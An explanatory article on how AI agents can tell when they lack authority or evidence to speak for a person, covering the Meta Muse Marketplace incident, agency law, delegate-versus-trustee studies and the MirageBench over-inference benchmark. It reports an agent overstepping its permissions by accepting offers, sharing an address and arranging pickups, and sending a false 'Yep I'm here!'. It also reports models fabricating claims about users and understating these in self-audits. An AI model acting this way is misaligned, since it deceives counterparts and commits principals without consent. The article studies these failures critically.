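# How AI agents can recognise when they have no basis to speak for a person

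## What can go wrong when an agent speaks for someone

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. The model picks a step, the software performs it (sending a message, booking a table, changing a listing), and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. Many of these steps are messages to other people. An agent that clears an inbox replies to whoever wrote, and one that sells a used keyboard haggles with buyers. Large companies now offer such agents to the public. Meta announced its agent, Muse, in *Introducing Muse* on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI has a rival line of "always on" helpers that work inside Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

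An agent that writes to other people often speaks for its user. The user is then the *principal*, the person the agent acts or speaks for. The *counterpart* is the person or system the agent speaks to on the principal's behalf. The *record* is everything the agent holds about the principal: statements, instructions, past choices and stored memory. An agent has a *basis* for a statement when it has both authority and evidence, and it can have one without the other. Authority is the principal's permission, stated or reasonably implied, to say this thing or commit to it (the law has its own rules on when an agent's word binds the principal). Evidence must be about this principal in particular and must support the statement.

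An assistant's wrong guess about what its user wants does more damage when the assistant speaks for her than when it advises her. If the assistant tells her "you would probably prefer the later date", she knows whether the guess is right and can correct it on the spot. If it tells her colleague "she prefers the later date", the colleague has no way to check the statement and good reason to rely on it. The user is the only person who could correct it, but she is absent and may never learn that the conversation took place.

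### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in late September 2026. One was a Logitech keyboard, listed at CA$15 according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Muse accepted what Robb later called "a lowball price". Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* puts that price at $10, though the figure may be unreliable. Muse also gave the buyer Robb's home address for pickup. The buyer replied that he would try to come that night, and later settled on between 8 and 10 pm.

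Robb says he knew nothing of this. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) takes its timeline from a screenshot that Robb posted. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not there. The buyer, who had driven half an hour according to TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'*, waited until 9:38, then left and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. It told Robb what had happened only after that, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*.

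Muse made another error on a different item, apparently indicating to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that mistake to the Associated Press without further comment.

Robb and Meta disagreed about whether Muse had permission for the keyboard sale. David Singleton, of Meta's Muse team, wrote that the company's inquiries into similar complaints had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already at the building. He then went through the logs with Meta, and they partly supported both sides. According to SMARTmania, Muse had asked during set-up whether it could automatically send messages to interested buyers, and Robb had chosen "Allow Always". He had also typed a pickup address into the reply template himself.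 But he had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting any particular offer. Meta said its review had found no breach of its privacy rules, and Robb says the company promised to explain more clearly what that permission covers.

The table below takes Muse's acts one at a time.

| What Muse did in Robb's name | Authority | Evidence about Robb |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a low offer for the keyboard | In dispute: he had allowed automatic messages and expected to approve each offer | No sign that he would take that price |
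| Gave out his address | "Allow Always" covered it, though he had not realised this | Sound: he had entered the address himself |
| Agreed to a pickup that evening | In dispute, for the same reason as the price | No sign that he would be at home |
| Wrote "Yep I'm here!" | "Allow Always" arguably covered the sending of a reply | None, and the statement was false |
| Sent an apology and offered another day | Doubtful: permission to answer buyers may not stretch to a new commitment | The pickup had failed, but nothing showed that he wanted to apologise or to try again |
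| Indicated a price $100 under the minimum for another item | None: he had set a limit | The minimum itself contradicted the offer |

The address was correct, and the problem with it concerns only what Robb had agreed to. The greeting was arguably permitted, but Muse did not know where Robb was. That night, Muse proposed to Robb that the automatic replies should stop claiming he was at home "when I can't verify that", which is a rule about evidence. Robb told Muse to agree to no pickup without checking with him first, which is a rule about authority. Both rules were needed, because Robb's alone could still have allowed a false greeting at a pickup he had approved, and Muse's alone would still have let a stranger turn up for a sale Robb had never seen.

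Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Sentinel, a system separate from Muse that allows the actions Muse suggests, blocks them, or sends them to the user for approval. A safeguard of this kind sorts actions by permission, so once a user has chosen "Allow Always" for messages to buyers, it would probably not block an untrue message.

The buyer could not reliably tell which messages came from a person. Robb later suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse", so that a buyer would at least know that the assurance that the seller was there came from software. The two men cleared things up, and the buyer came back to buy something else.

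One case can't show how often such things happen. Most of the details come from Robb's own posts, and the times come from Muse's message to him. Muse had just made a mistake, so the times may also be wrong. But the case does show that a cheap keyboard, one broad permission and a canned reply are enough for this kind of error to happen.

### Maya and the March launch

A sale has a price, a place and a time, so mistakes in it come to light within hours. A misreported opinion can circulate for weeks. An invented case is useful here. Maya works at a company that is preparing to launch a product, and an AI assistant handles some of her messages. A colleague asks the assistant whether Maya supports delaying the launch to March. The record holds four items:

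- She once wrote that she would rather ship late than ship known bugs.
- Her calendar shows a holiday in March.
- She is an engineer.
- She told the assistant to handle scheduling emails.

A language model can easily produce a fluent reply from this, such as "Yes, Maya would rather take the time to get it right." The reply sounds like her, but she hasn't said it, and it doesn't follow from any of the four items.

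The remark about bugs comes closest to showing what Maya thinks. It ranks lateness against known bugs, so it applies to this launch only if the product has known bugs that a delay would fix, and the record doesn't show whether either is true. Maya could mean what she said and still oppose March, because she believes the bugs are gone or that two extra weeks would be enough. Her holiday shows where she will be but little about her opinion, since she may have booked it before anyone mentioned March. Her job is even weaker evidence. Assuming that Maya favours quality over speed because she is an engineer would be *over-inference*, a claim about a person that rests on a stereotype or on nothing.

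The remaining item, the instruction about scheduling emails, is the only one that concerns authority. It doesn't cover the colleague's question, because moving a launch is a product decision, even though the mention of a month makes it look like scheduling. The colleague may well take the answer into a meeting and count it as Maya's vote. The instruction does allow the assistant to find a time for Maya and the colleague to talk.

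The assistant therefore has more than one thing missing, and it helps to change the record a little so that each gap stands alone.

Suppose Maya had written in her private notes yesterday that March is the right call. The assistant would have excellent evidence of her opinion, but it would still have permission only for scheduling emails, and Maya may want to tell her manager first or stay out of the argument. The assistant lacks the *authority* to answer for her, so even a perfectly accurate answer would overstep, and searching the record for more evidence of her opinion wouldn't change that.

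Now suppose Maya had told the assistant to answer any question about the launch on her behalf, but the record contained only that instruction, her job title and the holiday. The assistant would have full authority to speak for her about the launch but *no evidence* of what she thought about March. Anything it said on the subject would be its own invention under her name, so it would first need to find out her view, usually by asking her.

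In a third version of the record, the evidence is *outdated or conflicting*. The remark about bugs is three years old and concerns another product, and last month Maya wrote that the company must not miss a trade fair in February. An assistant that searches the record for words like "late" may find the old remark, overlook the newer one and answer confidently. Relying on the latest message is sensible but can still mislead, since Maya may have meant only that a demonstration should be ready for the fair. Someone has to establish which statement still applies and what it was about.

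Finally, Maya may have *no settled view*. She is waiting for test results and has not made up her mind. Both "yes" and "no" are then false, and the accurate report is that she is undecided. The assistant needs evidence for that report too, because an empty record fits a Maya who is undecided just as well as a Maya who decided last week and told nobody. Asking her may be the only way to tell. This case also carries a risk that the others do not, which is that the assistant can help create the opinion it claims to report. A colleague who hears "yes" may tell the team that Maya is on board, and she then has to back out of a position she never took, or let it stand because backing out is awkward.

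### Abstention, coverage and calibration

An agent that notices one of these gaps can abstain. *Abstention* means withholding a statement or an action by declining, asking, or deferring to the principal. Suppose colleagues ask Maya's assistant ten questions in a day. It answers seven, takes two to Maya, and tells one colleague that it cannot speak for her on that subject. The assistant has abstained three times, but the two questions it took to Maya may still be answered later, by her or with her approval, so abstention does not have to mean refusal.

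When an agent abstains, it also withholds some answers that would have been right. This loss is usually expressed through *coverage*, the share of questions that the agent answers. Suppose an assistant is asked 100 questions about Maya's views, and an answer counts as right if it matches what she would have said. If the assistant answers all 100 and gets 70 right, its coverage is 100 per cent and its accuracy is 70 per cent. Now suppose it answers only the 60 questions on which it is most confident, and gets 54 right. Coverage falls to 60 per cent, accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 90 per cent, and false statements in Maya's name fall from 30 to 6. However, the assistant would have answered 16 of the 40 skipped questions correctly. Accuracy should therefore be reported with coverage, because an agent can reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easiest questions.

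To decide which questions not to answer, the assistant needs a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the assistant gives fifty answers, each with 80 per cent confidence, about forty should be correct. If only thirty are, its accuracy is 60 per cent and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A colleague who acts on "Maya almost certainly agrees" then takes a larger risk than the wording suggests.

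An assistant can be well calibrated and still have no basis to speak for its principal. Suppose 70 of the 100 engineers at Maya's company favour the delay, and each engineer has an assistant with only that figure to go on. Every assistant answers "yes, with 70 per cent confidence". They are right for 70 engineers, which is perfect calibration, but they misreport the other 30. No assistant could tell whether its own principal was among those 30, and Maya's would have given the same answer whatever she thought.

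## Whether the person has authorised the agent to speak

A woman may know exactly how her husband of thirty years will vote, but a ballot she filled in for him would still be invalid. Likewise, Maya's assistant may correctly predict her opinion of the March launch and still have no authority to give it to her colleague. Once the colleague hears it, Maya has to answer for it and can no longer change her mind in private.

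Agency law, which covers people who act for others, has the most developed account of this kind of permission. The usual reference in the United States is the Third Restatement of Agency, a summary of the law that courts often follow although no legislature enacted it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains its main definitions. They mostly concern acts with legal consequences, such as signing a contract. Telling a colleague what Maya thinks about March usually has no legal consequences, so the rules are a model here for her assistant and would rarely apply to it directly.

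### Actual and implied authority

An agent has *actual authority* if, when acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, and bases that belief on the principal's "manifestations", meaning what the principal has expressed to the agent in words or conduct. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* splits this into two questions: whether the belief is reasonable, and whether it rests on those manifestations. A belief based on Maya's private note that March is the right call would fail on the second question, because the note shows what she thinks, but she never expressed a wish that the assistant tell anyone. If the assistant says "yes" without authority and Maya turns out to agree, it still lacked authority when it spoke.

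Nobody spells out every step of a task, so actual authority also covers what the principal's words imply and acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers often call this *implied authority*. Open Casebook gives the example of a request to repair a car's brakes. The mechanic doesn't need permission to pick up a half-inch socket. The request plainly doesn't authorise developing new braking technology in a laboratory, and ordering the necessary parts falls somewhere between the two.

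Maya told her assistant to handle scheduling emails. That implies permission to read her calendar, propose times, and tell a colleague that she is away for part of March, though perhaps not where she is going. It probably doesn't imply permission to take a position on the launch date. The assistant can handle scheduling emails without doing that, so it is neither necessary nor incidental to what she asked for.

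Implied authority can extend further than a principal expects. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over roof shingles that homeowners had hired roofers to install. The roofers ordered the shingles and opened the packages, which carried contract terms. The court held that those terms bound the homeowners, even though they had never handled the packaging. People who delegate a task may therefore also delegate acceptance of the contract terms that come with it, so an assistant has good reason to tell its principal about any such terms before accepting them.

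### What the counterpart may believe

A third party usually can't see what the principal told the agent. The law protects third parties through *apparent authority*, which exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) distinguishes this from actual authority, which depends on the agent's own reasonable belief.

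Suppose Maya tells her team, "Ask my assistant anything about the launch," but privately limits the assistant to scheduling. If the assistant then says that she supports a March launch, it has gone beyond its actual authority, but her colleagues have good reason to believe it. Now suppose Maya has told them nothing, and the assistant writes, "I am authorised to speak for Maya." This statement creates no apparent authority. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency* states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

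The principal can also become responsible by keeping quiet. Under the Restatement's rule on estoppel, a person who carelessly lets others believe that someone acts for them, or who learns of the belief and takes no reasonable steps to correct it, may be liable to those who relied on it. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If Maya withdraws the assistant's permission but doesn't tell her team, they may reasonably keep trusting its replies.

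A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which is called *ratification* and has the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. If Maya reads the assistant's "yes" and tells her colleague that it was right, the statement becomes hers. But nobody can ratify the act of someone who neither was their agent nor claimed to be. The American Law Institute reports a Ninth Circuit case that applied this rule, in which the plaintiff argued that the five defendants had ratified an unlawful text message sent by AC Referral, a company that was not a party to the suit. Relying on ratification is also risky for an assistant, because Maya may refuse, and by then her colleague will have heard the answer.

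A human agent who claims authority she lacks also takes a financial risk. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, anyone who makes a contract on another's behalf implicitly promises the other side that she has the power to do so. If she lacks that power, she must compensate the other side for its losses, including what it would have gained from the deal, even if she honestly believed she had permission. She isn't liable if the principal ratifies the contract, if the other side knew she had no authority, or if she gave notice that she wasn't promising she had it.

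### What carries over to software

Under the traditional rule, a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent" in this legal sense, "even when serving an intermediary function" (Kleinberger, 2011). The textbook is older than today's AI assistants, but the reasons for the rule still hold. A program has no property from which to pay damages, so the threat of liability can't make it careful, and anyone who relies on its false claim of authority has to seek compensation from the user or a company. It also can't owe loyalty the way a human agent does.

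Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract for its user even if no person reviewed the terms. The user may therefore have to honour the deal even though the software is not legally an agent.

The test of reasonable belief needs adapting because it is unclear whether a language model believes anything. A workable substitute is to ask what a careful human assistant with the same record would conclude that Maya wanted said. A reviewer can apply this test to a log without knowing what happens inside the model. Authority must still come from the principal, so an email from the colleague claiming that "Maya is happy for you to answer" does not count as a manifestation by Maya.

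An agent's authority can also end without the principal withdrawing the instruction. Under section 3.09, this happens when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. An assistant with permission to confirm a launch date should no longer confirm it if the company recalls the product. A program that only checks whether a permission box is ticked would not detect this change, though a human agent would notice it without a reminder.

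Under the Restatement, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty only if the agent discloses the important facts. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Designers could apply the same standard to permission screens. When Robb gave Muse "Allow Always" permission, he consented to a type of act, sending messages, but he didn't understand that those messages could close a sale.

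### Delegates and trustees

Even if Maya authorises her assistant to speak about the launch, that doesn't settle whether it should repeat her opinion or argue for whatever would serve her best. Political theorists have long disagreed about the same choice for elected representatives, who can act as *delegates* and vote as their constituents would, or as *trustees* and vote on their own judgment of what is good for their constituents. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative "owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

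Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), thought that each side was partly right. On her account, a representative acts in the interest of the people represented and stays responsive to them. The representative may go against their wishes, but not persistently, and owes them an explanation for doing so. An assistant that privately overrides Maya's opinion for her own good gives her no explanation, so it fails Pitkin's test even if its judgment is excellent.

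Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, measured how much the choice between delegate and trustee matters when a language model represents people. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 invented American voters: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models, all now superseded, then voted yes or no on behalf of each voter. The results cover ten contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation.

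As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they scored how good each outcome would be for the person on a scale from 0 to 100, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. The simpler version of the formula gave each option a total of *αS* + (1 − *α*)*L*, where *S* is the option's short-term score, *L* is its long-term score and *α* is the weight on the short term. The vote went to the option with the higher total. The other version used scores for six five-year periods and gave less weight to later ones.

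One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican who manages an arts organisation's staff and looks after her elderly parents. On universal healthcare, a Claude model scored "yes" at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and "no" at 75 and 50. As Maria's delegate, Claude voted no, citing her fiscal conservatism. As her trustee, it would vote yes if the long term counted for more than half of the total score, even though nothing about Maria had changed.

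The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, with no voter in the prompt, and counted how often the votes matched that view. The table gives the results for contested policies.

| Votes matching the model's own default | As delegate | As trustee, weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
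| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |

When the models acted as trustees, their votes moved towards their own opinions, mostly for voters who disagreed with them. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The shift was also larger for poorer voters. Agreement with the default rose from 54 to 76 per cent for those earning under $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 per cent for those earning over $100,000.

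The trustees also had an advantage, because on most policies with expert consensus they voted with the experts more often than the delegates did. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100.

Part of the shift may come from the scoring method. The researchers also tested a reversed wording of each policy. GPT-4o mini, acting as trustee, voted to raise the minimum wage in 99 per cent of cases and to freeze or lower it in 61 per cent, so many of those votes must contradict each other. The voters are invented, so no one can check whether the delegates voted as real people would have, or whether the trustees served anyone's interests. Even the delegates had no opinion to pass on unless the biography contained one, and they often guessed from party and background.

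But the study shows that the same model with the same information can give opposite answers in a person's name, depending on its role. Permission to "represent me" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the role. Fulay and colleagues argue that users should know when a system acts as a trustee. An assistant that speaks to others should also act as a delegate unless its principal has clearly asked it to be a trustee, because a counterpart who hears "Maya supports March" will take it as Maya's view, not as advice about what is good for her.

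### Substituted judgment

When a patient can't make medical decisions, a surrogate, often a spouse or an adult child, makes them instead. Under *substituted judgment*, the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen, judging by the patient's past statements, values and way of life. Under the *best interests* standard, the surrogate chooses what would be best for the patient, weighing the benefits of treatment against its burdens. These standards can conflict. If a devout Jehovah's Witness needs a blood transfusion to survive, substituted judgment would usually lead to refusal, while a view of best interests that looked only at survival would lead to consent.

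American surrogates generally follow the patient's explicit instructions first, then use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would want. If they know too little about the patient to do that, they choose what is in the patient's best interests. Substituted judgment may require the surrogate to apply the patient's known values to a treatment the patient never considered. The surrogate's authority comes from the patient's appointment or from the law, not from skill at judging what the patient would want, and it is needed because the patient can't decide.

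Maya has made no such appointment, and she can decide for herself. Her assistant may reason about what she would want in order to draft a reply for her to approve, but it has no reason to send that reply as hers when it can ask her. If Maya is slow to answer, the assistant doesn't become her surrogate, because she can still make her own decisions when she is busy.

The standard becomes a fiction when there is no evidence of what the person would want. In 1977 the highest court of Massachusetts applied it to Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability, who had never been able to form a view on leukaemia treatment. The court still asked what he would have chosen. Its answer may have been humane, but it could only have come from the judges' own reasoning.

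### Developers' written rules

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026. The company wants its models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a case, while staying faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on how models can get this wrong. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. The model may suggest that a user think again before sending an angry email, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as though the user had already decided.

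That rule separates prediction from authority, much as agency law does. It still allows some assumptions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the updated Model Spec also has a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of people's preferences. OpenAI (2025) had already told its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

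The rules become stricter when the model acts for the user, and Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives several examples. Before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes limits of $4,000 and twenty-four hours. It must stay within them even if exceeding them would serve the user. Another user asks the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

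A third example shows that the purpose of an instruction matters as well as its wording. A user asks the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check once and order it if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, the model shouldn't question him.

Knowing a fact about someone doesn't give an agent permission to share it. For example, a user who has told ChatGPT in one conversation that she is pregnant asks it in another to write an email requesting a different restaurant for a meal with colleagues. The email may mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy. Although the information is accurate and explains the request, she hasn't given permission to share it.

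Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. The invented death fits this description, since lying to customer service would be wrong even if the user had authorised it. Maya's case is harder because what the assistant writes might be plausible, well-meant and even true.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It should look for the most plausible reading of what someone wants, without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If another AI agent relays an approval it has no power to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, which it may need to check. This comes close to the rule that an agent can't create its own authority. Mowshowitz writes that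 OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic puts more weight on character and virtue. For an assistant answering Maya's email, both approaches lead to much the same advice, though a specific rule is easier to check against a log.

These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives some of the reasons: training can lag behind the text and can't cover every situation, and a model may learn the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

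The job-offer rule also depends on the reader being the person the answer describes. When the assistant writes to Maya's colleague, stating an assumption is not enough, because Maya isn't there to correct it. The assistant can solve this by showing her the draft before sending it. Until she approves a draft, it can still tell the colleague that it can't speak for her on the launch date.

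## Whether the person's record supports the statement

Suppose Maya has now authorised her assistant to answer for her on the launch, but its only evidence is a survey in which 90 of her company's 100 engineers favour the delay. As in the earlier example with a majority of 70, if every engineer's assistant answers "yes" from this figure, the assistants can be perfectly calibrated and still misreport the 10 engineers in the minority. A manager who polled the assistants would count 100 votes for the delay and none against.

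Each assistant needs evidence that would differ between an engineer who favours the delay and one who doesn't. A larger survey wouldn't provide that, so it wouldn't help the ten engineers who oppose the delay.

### Statistical and individual evidence

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this problem for decades, because courts often refuse to hold someone liable on a statistic alone. In the gatecrasher case, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen put forward in 1977, 1,000 people are watching a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers issued no tickets and are suing one spectator picked at random. There is a 50.1 per cent chance that he didn't pay, and a civil claim usually needs only a probability above one half. Yet most people think he shouldn't be held liable, and they still hesitate if the share of gatecrashers rises to 90 per cent. If a police officer testifies that she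 saw him climb the fence, they no longer hesitate, even though police officers make mistakes too.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss two cases with equal probabilities. In the first, a bus causes harm, and an eyewitness who is right about 70 per cent of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the second, nobody saw the bus, but the company runs 70 per cent of the buses in the area. Courts readily accept the eyewitness's testimony but are reluctant to rely on the market share.

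In "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that the difference is causal. If the bus was a Blue Bus, that helps explain why the witness said it was, but the accident had no effect on the company's market share. Likewise, Maya's opinion would explain a note in which she wrote that March is the right call, but it explains almost nothing about the result of the survey, in which she was one of a hundred respondents.

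Enoch and colleagues use a different criterion, *sensitivity*, from the theory of knowledge. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same and would still have pointed to Blue Bus. In *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, Enoch and Fisher attribute the suspicion of statistical evidence to this lack of sensitivity. This is also a reply to the complaint that eyewitness evidence is statistical too. A witness's being "right 70 per cent of the time" is a frequency, but what she says depends on which bus she saw.

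For Maya's assistant, the question is whether it would have answered differently if she had opposed the delay. It wouldn't have if it had only the survey, but it probably would have if it had her note, because she would have written a different one. A developer can check this with a *swap test*, which replaces Maya's record with another engineer's. If the other engineer wrote the opposite and the answer stays the same, it doesn't depend on the record.

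The main objection is that courts should care about being right, so if both kinds of evidence are right 70 per cent of the time, it seems odd to reject one because it fails a test for knowledge. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, accepts that epistemic reasons other than accuracy don't neatly show that statistics are insufficient for liability, and credits Enoch and colleagues with making the point earlier. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch and colleagues stress that they never thought the epistemic account alone could justify conclusions about what evidence law should be. They rest the practical case on incentives. If a court holds a spectator liable because of how many other people sneaked in, he is liable whether or not he pays, so the law gives him no reason to pay.

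This reply applies fairly well to assistants. Maya can change what her colleagues hear in her name by telling her assistant something new, but only if it answers from her record rather than from the survey. The objection keeps some force when little is at stake. If the assistant is ordering sandwiches for a meeting, a guess based on what most people like may be good enough, though it is still a guess about most people. A digital twin is a language model given data about one person to predict that person's answers. It can also score well on questions that most people answer alike, so a high score alone doesn't show that it has learned what distinguishes that person.

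### Checking a draft claim by claim

Suppose the assistant has used the original record to draft four sentences for Maya's colleague, about Maya's remark on bugs, her holiday in March, her job and her instruction about scheduling emails. It can check the draft in three steps before sending it.

The assistant first splits the draft into claims, statements that could each be true or false on their own. "She and her manager have discussed it and agree on March" contains at least three: that they talked, that Maya favours March, and that her manager does. If the assistant checks the sentence as a whole, it can accept unsupported claims because one of the others is true.

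For each claim, the agent looks for a specific item in the record that supports it. An item on the same topic isn't enough. The agent checks whether the item could be true while the claim is false, and how unusual the circumstances would have to be for that to happen.

Finally, it labels the claim. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, use four labels, which the table applies to Maya.

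| Sentence in the draft | Closest item in the record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Maya has written that she would rather ship late than ship known bugs." | Her remark, which the sentence restates | Grounded |
| "She probably can't attend launch meetings during her holiday in March." | The calendar entry, plus the common-sense step that people on holiday usually miss meetings | Reasonable |
| "As an engineer, she puts quality ahead of deadlines." | Her job, which supports the claim only through a belief about engineers | Stereotype |
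| "She and her manager have discussed it and agree on March." | None | Fabricated |

Sun and colleagues count grounded and reasonable claims as acceptable, and stereotyped and fabricated ones as over-inference. The boundaries are not always sharp. For example, they class as reasonable the claim that a user "might be a night owl", based on a message sent at 4 am after a night of watching anime. One late night is weak evidence of a habit, so whether the claim is reasonable depends largely on the word "might". An assistant that drops the hedge and tells someone else "she's a night owl" is making a claim that the message barely supports.

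Deleting the last two sentences would not make Maya's draft safe to send. The record supports the other two, but the colleague asked whether she backs the delay and will probably take the remark about bugs as a yes. The assistant therefore has to add the answer implied by the whole message, "Maya supports delaying the launch to March", to its list of claims, and nothing in the record supports it.

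### How often models go beyond the record

Sun and colleagues built MirageBench, a benchmark that measures how often language models make unsupported claims about their users. They invented 150 people, each with a profile of 15 attributes, and showed the models only three statements from each. In a typical set, the person mentions working as a software engineer in Seattle, spending a weekend rock climbing, and having a cat that knocked over the morning coffee. Fifty of the people fit common stereotypes, fifty defy them (one is a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights), and fifty do neither.

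Twelve models then carried out six tasks for each person. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as judge: it split the responses into 143,616 claims and gave each one of the four labels. The main measure is

over-inference rate = (stereotyped claims + fabricated claims) ÷ all claims.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 9.3 per cent of claims were stereotyped and 39.4 per cent were fabricated, a total of 48.7 per cent. The judge could see the full profile but was told to use it only to mark contradictions. A guess that matched the profile still counted as over-inference, because the model had no evidence for it when it wrote.

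On average, 31.1 per cent of the models' claims about a person were fabricated and 10.5 per cent were stereotyped, a combined rate of 41.6 per cent. The combined rate was between 35 and 49 per cent for every model and depended heavily on the task. Only about a quarter of the claims restated something the person had revealed.

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference rate |
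|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

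A stated hobby can suggest a gift, such as a chalk bag for a climber. But none of the three statements describes anyone's home, so the models made up details they associate with the person's job, or details such as warm lighting and a few plants.

Writing a recommendation letter is closest to the work of an agent that speaks for someone, because another person will read the letter and may act on it. The models fabricated two-fifths of the claims in these letters, often achievements of the kind such letters need, such as mentoring junior colleagues.

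The set-up makes guessing likely, because it tells the models to be "specific and personalized" and asks them to describe a home they know nothing about. The judge also marked claims that the request took for granted, such as that a user who wants a weekend itinerary is planning a trip. An assistant with years of Maya's email would probably do better on many questions, so 42 per cent isn't an estimate of how often it would misreport her. The differences between tasks are more useful because they suggest that the risk grows the further a question is from what the person has revealed.

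The over-inference rate was 37.0 per cent for people who defied stereotypes, against 44.8 for those who fitted them and 43.9 for the neutral group. A likely explanation is that a revealed fact, such as a kindergarten teacher's 500-pound deadlift, made the models less likely to rely on the stereotype. The lower rate doesn't mean that people who defy stereotypes are safer, because it counts unsupported claims whether or not they are false, and a stereotype does more harm when it is wrong.

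All of these figures depend on the judge's labels. To check them, a human annotator labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's choices. The two gave the same label in 89.8 per cent of cases, and agreed on whether a claim was over-inference in 95.0 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.863 for the exact label and 0.900 for over-inference. The human was stricter in 14 of the 20 disagreements about over-inference, so the published rates may be slightly too low. With only one annotator, the check can't show whether other people would label the claims the same way.

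### Asking a model to audit itself

After each task, Sun and colleagues asked the model to label the claims in its own response. The table compares the over-inference rate from this self-audit with the rate from the judge.

| Model | Self-audit | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 33.0% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 40.8% | 45.4% |
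| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
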